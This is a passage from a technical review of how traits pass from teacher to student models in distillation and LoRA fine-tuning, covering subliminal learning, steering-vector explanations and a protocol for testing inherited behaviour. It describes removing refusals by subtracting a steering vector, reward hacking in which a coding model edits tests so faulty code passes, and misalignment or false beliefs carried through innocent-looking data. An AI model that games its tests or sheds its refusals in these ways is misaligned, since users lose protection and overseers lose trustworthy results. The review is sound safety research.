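In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can lose refusals by learning from a less cautious teacher that answered only harmless prompts. To suppress the teacher's refusals, they computed a steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracted it at several strengths. The teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts at each strength. The researchers then trained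 a rank-16 QLoRA student, based on the same model, on the answers that passed a check for repetition and other failures.

The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests got an unsafe answer.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
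| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, the retained fraction was 0.33 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen, with the unsteered model as the baseline. König and colleagues subtract the control student's score instead, which gives 0.32 and 0.61. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen student changed gradually. Testing a moderately damaged teacher with only one student can therefore miss harm that would appear in another.

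The control students gained only one or two points, so fine-tuning on ordinary answers was not the main cause. But König and colleagues did not test steering in a random direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher, whatever the direction. This is a particular concern for Llama at the strongest setting, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate. The shape of each curve is uncertain because there were only 100 requests.

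The control is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a student that refuses less doesn't show that its teacher was unsafe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) used LoRA to distil harmless tasks and found that students complied with more harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text around each example, made this worse.

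A safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. *DART* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models when differences between demographic groups are relevant, found that a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the teacher's limits on harmful output. The researchers suggest that explicit task knowledge may transfer more easily than unstated constraints. This fits how imitation works, since an answer can show how to solve a task without showing what the teacher would refuse to write.

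Students can also learn from a teacher without picking up its excessive refusal. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) was a steered model that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students, trained by on-policy distillation, became safer but did not start refusing harmless instructions. The method is designed to apply the teacher's signal only in limited places, which may explain why the students learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming excessively cautious.

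Released reasoning models offer less controlled evidence. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train students based on Llama and Qwen. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the opening sentence of the Llama student's reasoning largely determined whether it refused, and that the same patterns appeared in the Qwen student. Because the students came from different model families, their shared teacher is a plausible cause.

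*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models endorsed stereotypes more often after harmless prompts (10.5% versus 4.9%) but were less likely to leak private information in most tests. They refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, but refused too many harmless ethics questions. These averages don't include the teachers' own rates, so they don't show how much of the difference the distilled models inherited.

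### Reward hacking after filtering

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. Another model trained on data that includes such solutions can learn to cheat too.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every example of cheating from a set of example solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring attempts. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout the reinforcement learning, and the model's honest success rate reached about 0.78.

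Askin and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from realistic training environments, where removing episodes of reward hacking did not prevent later misalignment. The study they cite tested whether the model behaved badly more broadly, while *Countdown-Code* tested whether the same kind of cheating returned. Cheating in *Countdown-Code* was also easy to identify with certainty, unlike a faintly gloomy tone or a habit of treating tasks as games.

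It is harder to choose which examples to delete when nobody knows which ones cause a behaviour. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test on 25,000 fine-tuning examples for OLMo. The researchers scored each example on how much it was likely to contribute to an unwanted behaviour, using methods that ranged from reading the text to examining activations. They deleted the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model with LoRA and compared the results with random deletion. Filtering worked less well than they had hoped.

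### When the teacher has an adapter

The traits of Google's Gemini models and of the Gemma and Qwen teachers came from their developers' training, not from adapters. Applying those results to a teacher such as the homework team's merged model is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and identical outputs would have the same effect whatever produced them. However, an adapter's side effects may be weaker than the traits in these studies, or may never appear on the prompts used for distillation, just as a learned shortcut does not appear when its cue is missing.

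Askin and colleagues, and Tang and Yen, both provide more direct evidence because their teachers carried adapters. But they deliberately trained those adapters to produce harmful advice or to change decisions about harm, so their results don't show how much of an accidental side effect would pass to a student.

Unlike the researchers who worked with finished models, a developer with an adapter can use the base model without it to write replacement answers. The homework team could have the base model answer general requests and the adapted model answer maths problems, as long as the base model behaved well on those general requests. Tang and Yen did something similar by replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's. Their students avoided harm more often, with no significant change in accuracy on new questions.

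## Traits passed on through unrelated data, and why LoRA matters

In subliminal learning, a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through text that has no visible connection to the trait, such as a list of numbers. Developers can't pick out and replace the bad answers in such data, because none of them looks bad. Much of the debate about subliminal learning is about whether it depends on LoRA.

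In most of the experiments below, only the student uses LoRA. The teacher is usually an ordinary model whose trait comes from a system prompt or a steering vector, and the student is a copy of the same model with a new adapter. A separate part below covers tests with fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the case of a teacher whose trait is carried by an adapter.

### The number-sequence experiment

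Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, were the first to describe the effect, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Their experiments follow four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, with a system prompt or by fine-tuning.
2. Have this teacher write data in a narrow domain, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.
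3. Delete anything that refers to the trait. Number sequences must also match a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data, then test it for the trait.

Students trained on numbers from the owl-prompted teacher chose owls much more often than the original model did. They also chose owls more often than control students, which were trained on numbers generated without the owl prompt. The control is important because training on numbers can by itself change which animals a model names.

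Misalignment, a more worrying trait, was passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it write reasoning for maths problems. They kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

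In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from a teacher with the trait. He and his colleagues also read many examples and found no sign of the trait.

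Data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. This is stronger evidence against a hidden reference to owls in the numbers, because any capable model might pick up such a reference. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Even models from one family are usually too different for a trait to pass between them through unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and trained several LoRA students on numbers it generated. A student built from the same 7B model named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. For students built from the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 14B versions, the change ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Assuming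 the prompted teacher always named cats, the 7B student's retained fraction was 0.67.

### The theorem about one training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer of this kind is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly changing its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever data the step uses.

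The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that fine-tuning moved the teacher to θ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is a small number. On a given prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A step with learning rate η then moves the student's weights by

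ηεJᵀJd

The dot product of this movement with d shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

d · (ηεJᵀJd) = ηε‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning had no effect on its outputs for that prompt. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the prompt or of d, so the prompt can ask for numbers while d encodes a love of owls.

The result breaks down if the student starts somewhere else. With a student at θ + D, the dot product becomes

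ηε‖Jd‖² − η(Jd) · (JD)

The new term can be positive or negative, and it outweighs the other if the distance between the two starting points is large compared with how far fine-tuning moved the teacher. The student then mostly learns the general differences between the two models.

The theorem guarantees only the direction of one small training step. In practice, students take many steps and usually train on a sample of the teacher's text instead of its exact outputs, so the theorem can't predict how strongly they will acquire a trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given a system prompt to love owls, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

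The theorem doesn't require LoRA, which if anything weakens its guarantee. A new adapter's first step can change the weights only through its random matrix A. By the same algebra, this step points towards the teacher on average over the possible values of A, but not necessarily for every value.

Cloud and colleagues used a small network that recognises handwritten digits to confirm that the effect can occur without LoRA. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images that were not digits. Blank and colleagues report that a student trained on just these outputs classified over 50% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

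### How the effect depends on rank

Nief and colleagues found that the effect in language models depends heavily on LoRA's settings. They repeated the animal experiment described earlier with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students, using LoRA at ten ranks from 1 to 512 and also full fine-tuning. They generated the data with six random seeds because results varied more between datasets than between training runs on the same dataset. They asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

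The table shows how often students named their teacher's animal when the system prompt was the same in training and testing.

| Rank | Wolf | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 18.6% | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
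| 128 | 37.1% | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

For each animal, transfer was strongest at a middle rank and mostly or entirely disappeared by rank 512. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank differed between animals, so a test at only one rank can miss the effect. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models and found transfer for only a few animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more at higher ranks.

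Some students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the untrained model did. At rank 1, for example, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers reduced the rate for wolves from 8.9% to 1.2%. Training on numbers may therefore suppress some answers regardless of the teacher's trait. A control student trained on ordinary numbers would be a better baseline than the untrained model, and comparing against it might reveal some transfer that isn't visible in this table.

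Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by learning the digit frequencies directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them. A larger adapter has more capacity to learn the frequencies directly, which might explain the decline at high ranks. They didn't establish which solution each student had learned.

### The system prompt as a switch

As in the earlier wolf example, the transferred preference often appears only under the system prompt used in training. The next table shows the rates for wolves at rank 8. The "Qwen" prompt is the model's default, which identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The "ChatGPT" prompt replaces those names with ChatGPT and OpenAI.

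| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with the default one. Someone who tested it only with the default prompt would conclude that it had inherited nothing.

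The effect of a prompt also depends on the animal. Under matching ChatGPT prompts, students of cat-loving and owl-loving teachers named the animal no more than 1.5% of the time at any rank from 2 to 256. For eagles, a prompt made of nonsense sentences produced rates of up to 46.2%, compared with 14.9% for a prompt that called the model Claude. This doesn't fit Nief and colleagues' conclusion that prompts naming a clear entity, such as Qwen or Claude, generally work better than those that don't.

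The trigger text can work better in a different position from the one used in training. Some student models were trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured owls, with the default text in the system prompt. At rank 128, these students named owls 13.5% of the time when the text was in the system prompt and 57.9% of the time when it was at the start of the user's message.

Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens to find where it produces the preference. A LoRA layer processes each token position separately, so it can output W₀x + sBAx at some positions and W₀x at the others. This is possible only while the adapter is separate from the base model. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the adapter was on only at the "Qwen" tokens in the system prompt, and most of it disappeared when the adapter was on everywhere except those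 tokens.

Most of the effect came from the feedforward parts of the early layers, which process each token separately. The adapter seems to add a signal at the word "Qwen" that reaches later tokens through attention. To test this, the researchers copied the early feedforward outputs from a model with the adapter and the Qwen prompt into a model with no adapter and the ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared after copying at many positions, but not at the last token before the answer, where no later token receives the signal.

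With an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the special tokens that mark each speaker's turn, which were then the only tokens that training and testing had in common. When the researchers removed these markers from both, the preference disappeared.

### Explanations based on tokens

Two explanations locate the signal in particular numbers. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some numbers are entangled with some words. A model calculates the score of every token in its vocabulary from the same list of a few thousand values, so it can't change each of more than 100,000 scores independently. If h is this list and uₜ is the vector for token t, the score is h · uₜ. Adding a small multiple c of the vector for "owl" to h changes the score of "087" by

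c(u_owl · u_087)

If this product is positive, a teacher that favours "owl" also writes "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to write "087" may then come to favour "owl".

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that students still acquired the trait when training excluded the entangled numbers. They attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions in a sequence where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Excluding these positions from training eliminated the effect. Tang and Yen compared opposite teachers in a similar way to find the words that carried part of an attitude toward harm.

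Divergence tokens show where the teacher's trait affects the data, but they don't explain why training a student to copy a few numbers would make it prefer owls.

### Explanations based on steering vectors

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector. Suppose a teacher's system prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a vector v to the base model's activations. A student built from the same model can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning to add v too. But v also changes how the model answers questions about animals, so the student also acquires the teacher's animal preference.

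To test this, they measured two vectors at the token that opens the model's reply. Let h be the activations, and take averages over the same prompts asking for numbers:

v_teacher = average of (h of the base model with the trait prompt − h of the base model with a neutral prompt)

v_student = average of (h of the student with a neutral prompt − h of the base model with a neutral prompt)

The teacher vector measures the effect of the trait prompt, and the student vector measures the effect of fine-tuning. The students were rank-8 LoRA models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Gemma-3-4b-it. During training, the change in their activations became closely aligned with the teacher vector. For control students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity with the teacher vector stayed around 0.1. After the researchers subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common, each student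 vector still resembled its own teacher vector and had little similarity to the others.

They then intervened on each vector to find out whether it was sufficient to produce the trait and whether the trait needed it.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v_teacher to the base model while it writes numbers, with no trait prompt | Students acquire the trait |
| Keep the trait prompt, but remove v_teacher while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
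| Add v_student to the untrained model while it answers questions | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Reset the student's activations along v_student to the base model's level | The student loses more than half of the trait |

For the last test, with u as the student vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h_student − (h_student · u)u + (h_base · u)u

This reverses the change that fine-tuning made along u and leaves every other direction alone.

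The results support the explanation, but a single vector doesn't account for everything. Adding v_student to the untrained Qwen model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats. In another test, adding v_teacher at the start of the reply made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, but the improvement was only 32% of that from the full prompt. The researchers also chose different layers and strengths for different tests, which makes it easier to find a setting that works.

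Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report a different result for prompted teachers. They found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not. They used Gemma and Llama. Blank and colleagues found much weaker subliminal learning in Gemma than in Qwen, so the vector's importance may vary between models.

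Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of both the teacher and the student. Transfer became 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. The noise has no meaning, so this is further evidence that the signal depends on the details of a model's weights.

### Predicting which traits transfer

If a student learns the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. For each, they added v_teacher to the untrained model and recorded how often the model named the animal. They compared this rate with that of a student trained on numbers from the corresponding teacher.

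The two rates were correlated for Qwen (0.752), and steering also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Neither steering nor training ever made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named them about as often as the steered model did.

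When the researchers steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activations also moved in the same directions, but no recognisable trait appeared. A student can therefore inherit a measurable change from its teacher even if its behaviour looks normal in every test.

The vector explanation also fits the need for teacher and student to share a base model. Qwen's and OLMo's representations of cats affect their number choices differently. Steering OLMo with its own cat vector would not help it predict the numbers of a Qwen model that prefers cats, so training on those numbers would not push OLMo towards that vector. In tests with ten traits, OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. When the test used two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained for instructions and the other for reasoning, each version's vectors helped predict the other's numbers, though less than its own. A new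 release built from the same pretrained model may therefore be close enough for subliminal learning, but this test measured only prediction, not whether a student acquired the trait.

### Teachers that were fine-tuned to have the trait

A model with a merged adapter always carries the adapter's trait, whereas a prompted teacher loses its trait without the prompt. The most relevant tests therefore use teachers with the trait in their weights, such as the misaligned teacher of Cloud and colleagues.

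Blank and colleagues made another teacher by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. They don't specify whether they trained this teacher with LoRA. Its LoRA student named cats 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the number data. In the main experiments, the student of a prompted teacher reached 67.7% after two passes. The fine-tuned teacher therefore passed on its preference much more weakly.

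A single vector again accounted for most of the effect. Removing v_teacher from the fine-tuned teacher while it generated numbers prevented transfer. Adding v_student to the untrained model produced 58% of the student's preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80% of that preference.

These results suggest that ordinary LoRA adapters could be effective sources of subliminal learning. The constant push that Gröger and colleagues found in adapters works like a steering vector. If the homework team used its merged model to write maths problems and then trained a new adapter for the original Llama model on them, the teacher and student would share a base model, so the push might pass from teacher to student. None of these studies tested whether an adapter's accidental side effects spread through generated data like this.

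Askin and colleagues came closest, using deliberately misaligned LoRA teachers and filtered maths solutions. But solutions written in words, unlike lists of numbers, can contain visible traces of careless work by the teacher, so the transfer may not have been subliminal.

### The role of the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. If two weights have steady gradients of 100 and 0.01, SGD moves the first 10,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

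Blank and colleagues found that students acquired the teacher's preference with Adam but not with SGD, even when the learning rates were adjusted so that both optimisers reached a similar training loss. They traced the difference to a small share of the LoRA weights with extremely large gradients. Under SGD, these weights dominate each update and mask a weak but consistent signal along v_teacher.

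Adam seems to help mainly by limiting how much the weights with the largest gradients change. When the researchers froze the top tenth of weights by gradient size and used the same step size for all the others, the trait transferred without Adam.

Nief and colleagues did get transfer with SGD, and found similar effects with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and the newer optimiser Muon. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also got transfer with SGD after an extensive search for suitable settings, though their teachers had stronger biases. Adam therefore makes transfer more reliable but is probably not essential.

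### Is subliminal learning a LoRA artifact?

Nief and colleagues conclude that passing on traits through unrelated data depends on LoRA. Blank and colleagues' results partly support this, since full fine-tuning on numbers generated by a prompted teacher did not raise the trait above its original level in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. But other experiments produced similar effects without LoRA.

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Student's training | Result |
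|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Full | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | Full | No transfer in three models |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Full | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector trained to produce the bias | Full | Transfer across four models |
| Cloud and colleagues, digit classifier | Training | Full | Transfer |
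| Cloud and colleagues, GPT-4.1 models | System prompt or fine-tuning | Not disclosed by OpenAI | Consistent transfer |

The digit classifier experiment shows that imitation can pass on unrelated abilities without LoRA, but the cause may differ in language models. The student classifier's accuracy stayed near chance when Blank and colleagues froze its weight matrices and trained only the constants it adds at each layer, which is much like learning a steering vector.

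The GPT-4.1 results don't support either side, because Cloud and colleagues trained these students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service might use LoRA, but OpenAI does not publish how it works.

The best evidence against the strong claim comes from Morgulis and Hewitt. They trained a steering vector to make a chosen statement as likely as possible, then added it to the teacher while it wrote 10,000 number sequences. They tested nine animals and eight longer statements, including the false claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi families. The biases transferred with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas teachers that were prompted instead had a clear effect only on Qwen.

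Morgulis and Hewitt trained each vector on the same questions they later used to test the students, so the effects may be smaller or absent on other questions. The evidence that the longer statements transferred is a rise in their probability, which remained low, rather than students repeating them. Even so, the experiments show that a strong enough signal can survive full fine-tuning.

The other language-model studies did not always compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on equal terms. In their steering experiments, Blank and colleagues trained LoRA students for ten passes with a learning rate of 0.0001, but gave fully fine-tuned students three passes at a tenth of that rate. Some of the weaker transfer in the fully fine-tuned students could come from less training.

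The decline at high ranks may also have more to do with step size than with rank. Nief and colleagues set α equal to the rank, which makes the scaling factor α/r equal to 1 at every rank, and they list a single learning rate of 0.0002. On Adam's first step, each number in B changes by about the learning rate η. For an input x, the size of the resulting change in each of the layer's outputs is about

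(α/r) × η × (|(Ax)₁| + |(Ax)₂| + … + |(Ax)ᵣ|)

The sum has r terms, so with α/r fixed at 1, the first step changes the output about 16 times as much at rank 512 as at rank 32. Keeping α fixed, as is usual, would cancel this growth. Without that, students at high ranks may have taken steps too large to pick up a faint signal. This is an inference from the algebra, but Morgulis and Hewitt cite a result that supports it. Feng (2026) found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data separately for each.

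LoRA probably makes subliminal learning much easier. A low-rank update has few ways to fit the teacher's numbers, and pushing every activation in the same direction is one of the simplest. Full fine-tuning can fit the numbers in many other ways, so the student may never learn a faint trait. This difference matters little in practice to people who train adapters on synthetic data, because they already use the method with the strongest effects.

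### Transfer to related traits

A student may also acquire a trait that resembles its teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this with rank-8 LoRA students and prompted teachers that shared their base models. For each of 30 colours, animals or cities, they trained a student on the outputs of a teacher that loved it. They then measured how the probabilities of all 30 answers had changed:

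SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log(P(z′ | student) / P(z′ | base model))

Here z is the teacher's favourite and z′ is a possible answer from the student. For example, SL(emerald, green) measures how much a student came to favour green when its teacher's favourite was emerald. In one experiment, the student's preference for green increased more than its preference for emerald.

Zhao and Zhong examined 900 students across 30 combinations of model, data and type of trait. In 678 of them (75%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The teacher's favourite came first in the other 25%, which still suggests that the trait was passed on to some extent, because with 30 possible answers it would come first only about 3% of the time by chance.

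In all 30 combinations, the gains were also concentrated among similar traits, such as shades of the same colour or animals of the same kind. The data included numbers, chemical symbols, Python code and solutions to GSM8K problems, so a maths dataset like the homework team's can carry such a signal too.

Related traits can compete during training. When the teacher loved vermilion, several shades of red had gained about equally in the student after 50 steps. By the end, the average probability of "red" had risen by a factor of about 50,000 compared with a control student, and that of "vermilion" by a factor of only 1.2. Large factors are possible when an answer starts out extremely unlikely, so they don't show how often the student said "red".

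A retained fraction based only on vermilion would be close to zero and miss this change. Zhao and Zhong tested only simple preferences, but the same could happen with more serious traits. For example, a teacher that flatters its users might produce a student that rarely flatters them but agrees with their mistakes.

Their results also favour steering vectors over token entanglement as the explanation, though the evidence is only correlational. Adding the teacher's prompt vector to the untrained model predicted the pattern of gains fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 experiments on Qwen2.5. Measures based on entangled numbers did worse, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44.

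### Paraphrases and transfer between model families

Most synthetic data is sentences rather than random numbers. Gisler and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues found that a biased teacher can pass on its trait just by paraphrasing existing text. Blank and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased answers from the Alpaca instruction data without changing their meaning, and a filter removed references to tigers. The student still acquired the preference, and a single vector again accounted for much of it.

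Nief and colleagues had found almost no transfer through numbers in the same Llama model. A model that appears not to pick up traits from numbers may therefore still pick them up from ordinary text, where the teacher has many more choices of wording.

Visible clues are also harder to rule out in ordinary text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a teacher model prompted to hold certain attitudes passed them to students from other model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions. When a Gemma 3 teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, for example, a Llama student named him as a favourite in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%, while control students trained on clean data never did.

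The attitudes may have passed through the meaning or style of the text. That would explain why this result seems to contradict the findings of Cloud's and Blank's teams, who used numbers and found that the teacher and student needed a shared base model. In the same test, a Gemma 4 student, from the teacher's own family, named Reagan only 6% of the time. A signal tied to the teacher's weights would be unlikely to work so much better in Llama and Qwen. In the data from a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom, some answers that passed the first filters used British expressions such as "bin liners". A student from any family can learn from clues like these, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

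## How to test whether a behaviour was inherited

A model can share a behaviour with its source without having inherited it. The model may have had the behaviour already, or training on any teacher's answers might have produced it.

### The test, step by step

The steps below work for a merged model or a distilled student, either of which we call the receiver. Each step rules out a particular false conclusion.

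1. Choose the trait, the prompts and the judge before looking at the receiver, and keep separate prompts for tuning. A team that picks the merge strength with the fewest bad answers on some prompts, then reports the rate on the same prompts, will think the merge is cleaner than it is. Aharon and colleagues used 50 maths problems for early probing, 200 others to choose adapter strengths and 1,319 for final scores.
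2. Check that every adapter matches its base model and is large enough to matter. Otherwise the team may blame merging for the damage done by a mismatched adapter, or announce that a trait disappeared when the adapter never had any effect. Aharon and colleagues measure size as the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, and require more than 1. One public "code" adapter scored 0.02. Size alone is not enough, because two of their four candidate adapters for Mistral v0.3 were large enough but came from v0.1 or v0.2.
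3. Measure the trait in the source, the source's base, the receiver before and the receiver after, with the same prompts and judge. This stops the team from counting the receiver's starting level as inherited. In a merge of several adapters, testing each one alone also shows whether a change came from a single adapter or from the combination.
4. Add a control. For a merge, replace the suspect adapter with a clean one of the same rank and similar size, trained for the same task. For a student, train an identical model on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. Without a control, the team may blame the source for a change that any merge or any fine-tuning would cause.
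5. Repeat with new random seeds, and generate the training data again each time. A single run can show a large effect, or none, by luck.
6. Repeat under several system prompts, including the one used in training, the one planned for deployment and an empty one. A trait tied to one prompt can be invisible under the others.
7. Repeat at several adapter strengths, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At 0 the scores should match the base model's, which checks the set-up. Higher strengths can expose a trait that is too faint to notice at 1. The control needs the same multipliers, because amplifying any adapter too much can damage a model.

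If a student still shows the trait more often than its control, swapping the teacher's answers to some of the prompts can help locate the cause.

### An invented case

Suppose the homework team notices that its merged model sometimes tells pupils that a wrong answer is right. The team has already used this model to write training answers for a smaller model and wants to know whether the smaller model inherited the habit.

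The team trains three students on the merged model's answers and three control students on the original Llama model's answers to the same prompts. Each run uses newly generated answers. Every model then marks 600 different wrong answers, once with the system prompt used in training and once with no system prompt. The table shows how often each model approved a wrong answer. Where there were three runs, the figure is their average.

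| Model | Training prompt | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama (source's base) | 4% | 4% |
| Merged model (source) | 40% | 38% |
| Small model before training | 2% | 3% |
| Students of the merged model | 20% | 6% |
| Control students | 8% | 5% |

Under the training prompt, the students' rate of this mistake rose by 18 points and the source's by 36, so the retained fraction is 0.5. But the rate also rose by 6 points in the control students, whose teacher rarely made the mistake. Only the remaining 12 points, a third of the source's rise, can be attributed to the merged model.

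Under the empty prompt, students and controls differ by one point, which could be chance. A team that ran only this test would conclude that the students had not inherited the trait. It might discover its mistake by increasing the strength of the students' adapters. If the students reached 14% at a strength of 1.5 and the controls stayed at 5%, the trait would be present under the empty prompt in a weaker form.

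Results also vary between training seeds. Suppose the three students scored 15%, 20% and 25% under the training prompt, and the controls 6%, 8% and 10%. If the team pools all 1,800 replies on each side and treats them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 10 to 14 points. But that interval ignores the variation between trained models, which affects what would happen if someone trained another student. A standard t-test that treats each trained model as one observation gives an interval from about 3 to 21 points. The trait probably did pass on, but how strongly is much less certain than the pooled interval implies.

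### How many replies to collect

Rare traits need large samples. To compare a rate of p₁ in one model with p₂ in another, the usual approximation for the number of replies needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the threshold at 5%, meaning that the test will report a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives

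n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

With 100 replies per model, the same test would detect this rise about one time in five. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 135 replies per model. A rise from 50% to 53% needs about 4,350, partly because rates near 50% vary more by chance.

The replies also have to be independent. Nief and colleagues asked 50 questions 100 times each, which produces 5,000 replies, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the effective sample size is 5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 460. Adding new questions therefore increases the effective sample size more than repeating old ones.

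Testing more traits raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 20 unrelated traits at the 5% threshold and none was inherited, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but increases the sample needed to distinguish rates of 2% and 5% from 585 to about 1,110.

### Reading the weights before reuse

Behavioural tests find only the traits that someone thought to measure. Inspecting the weights can suggest what else to test for, and adapters are convenient to inspect because their files contain only the changes to the base model's weights.

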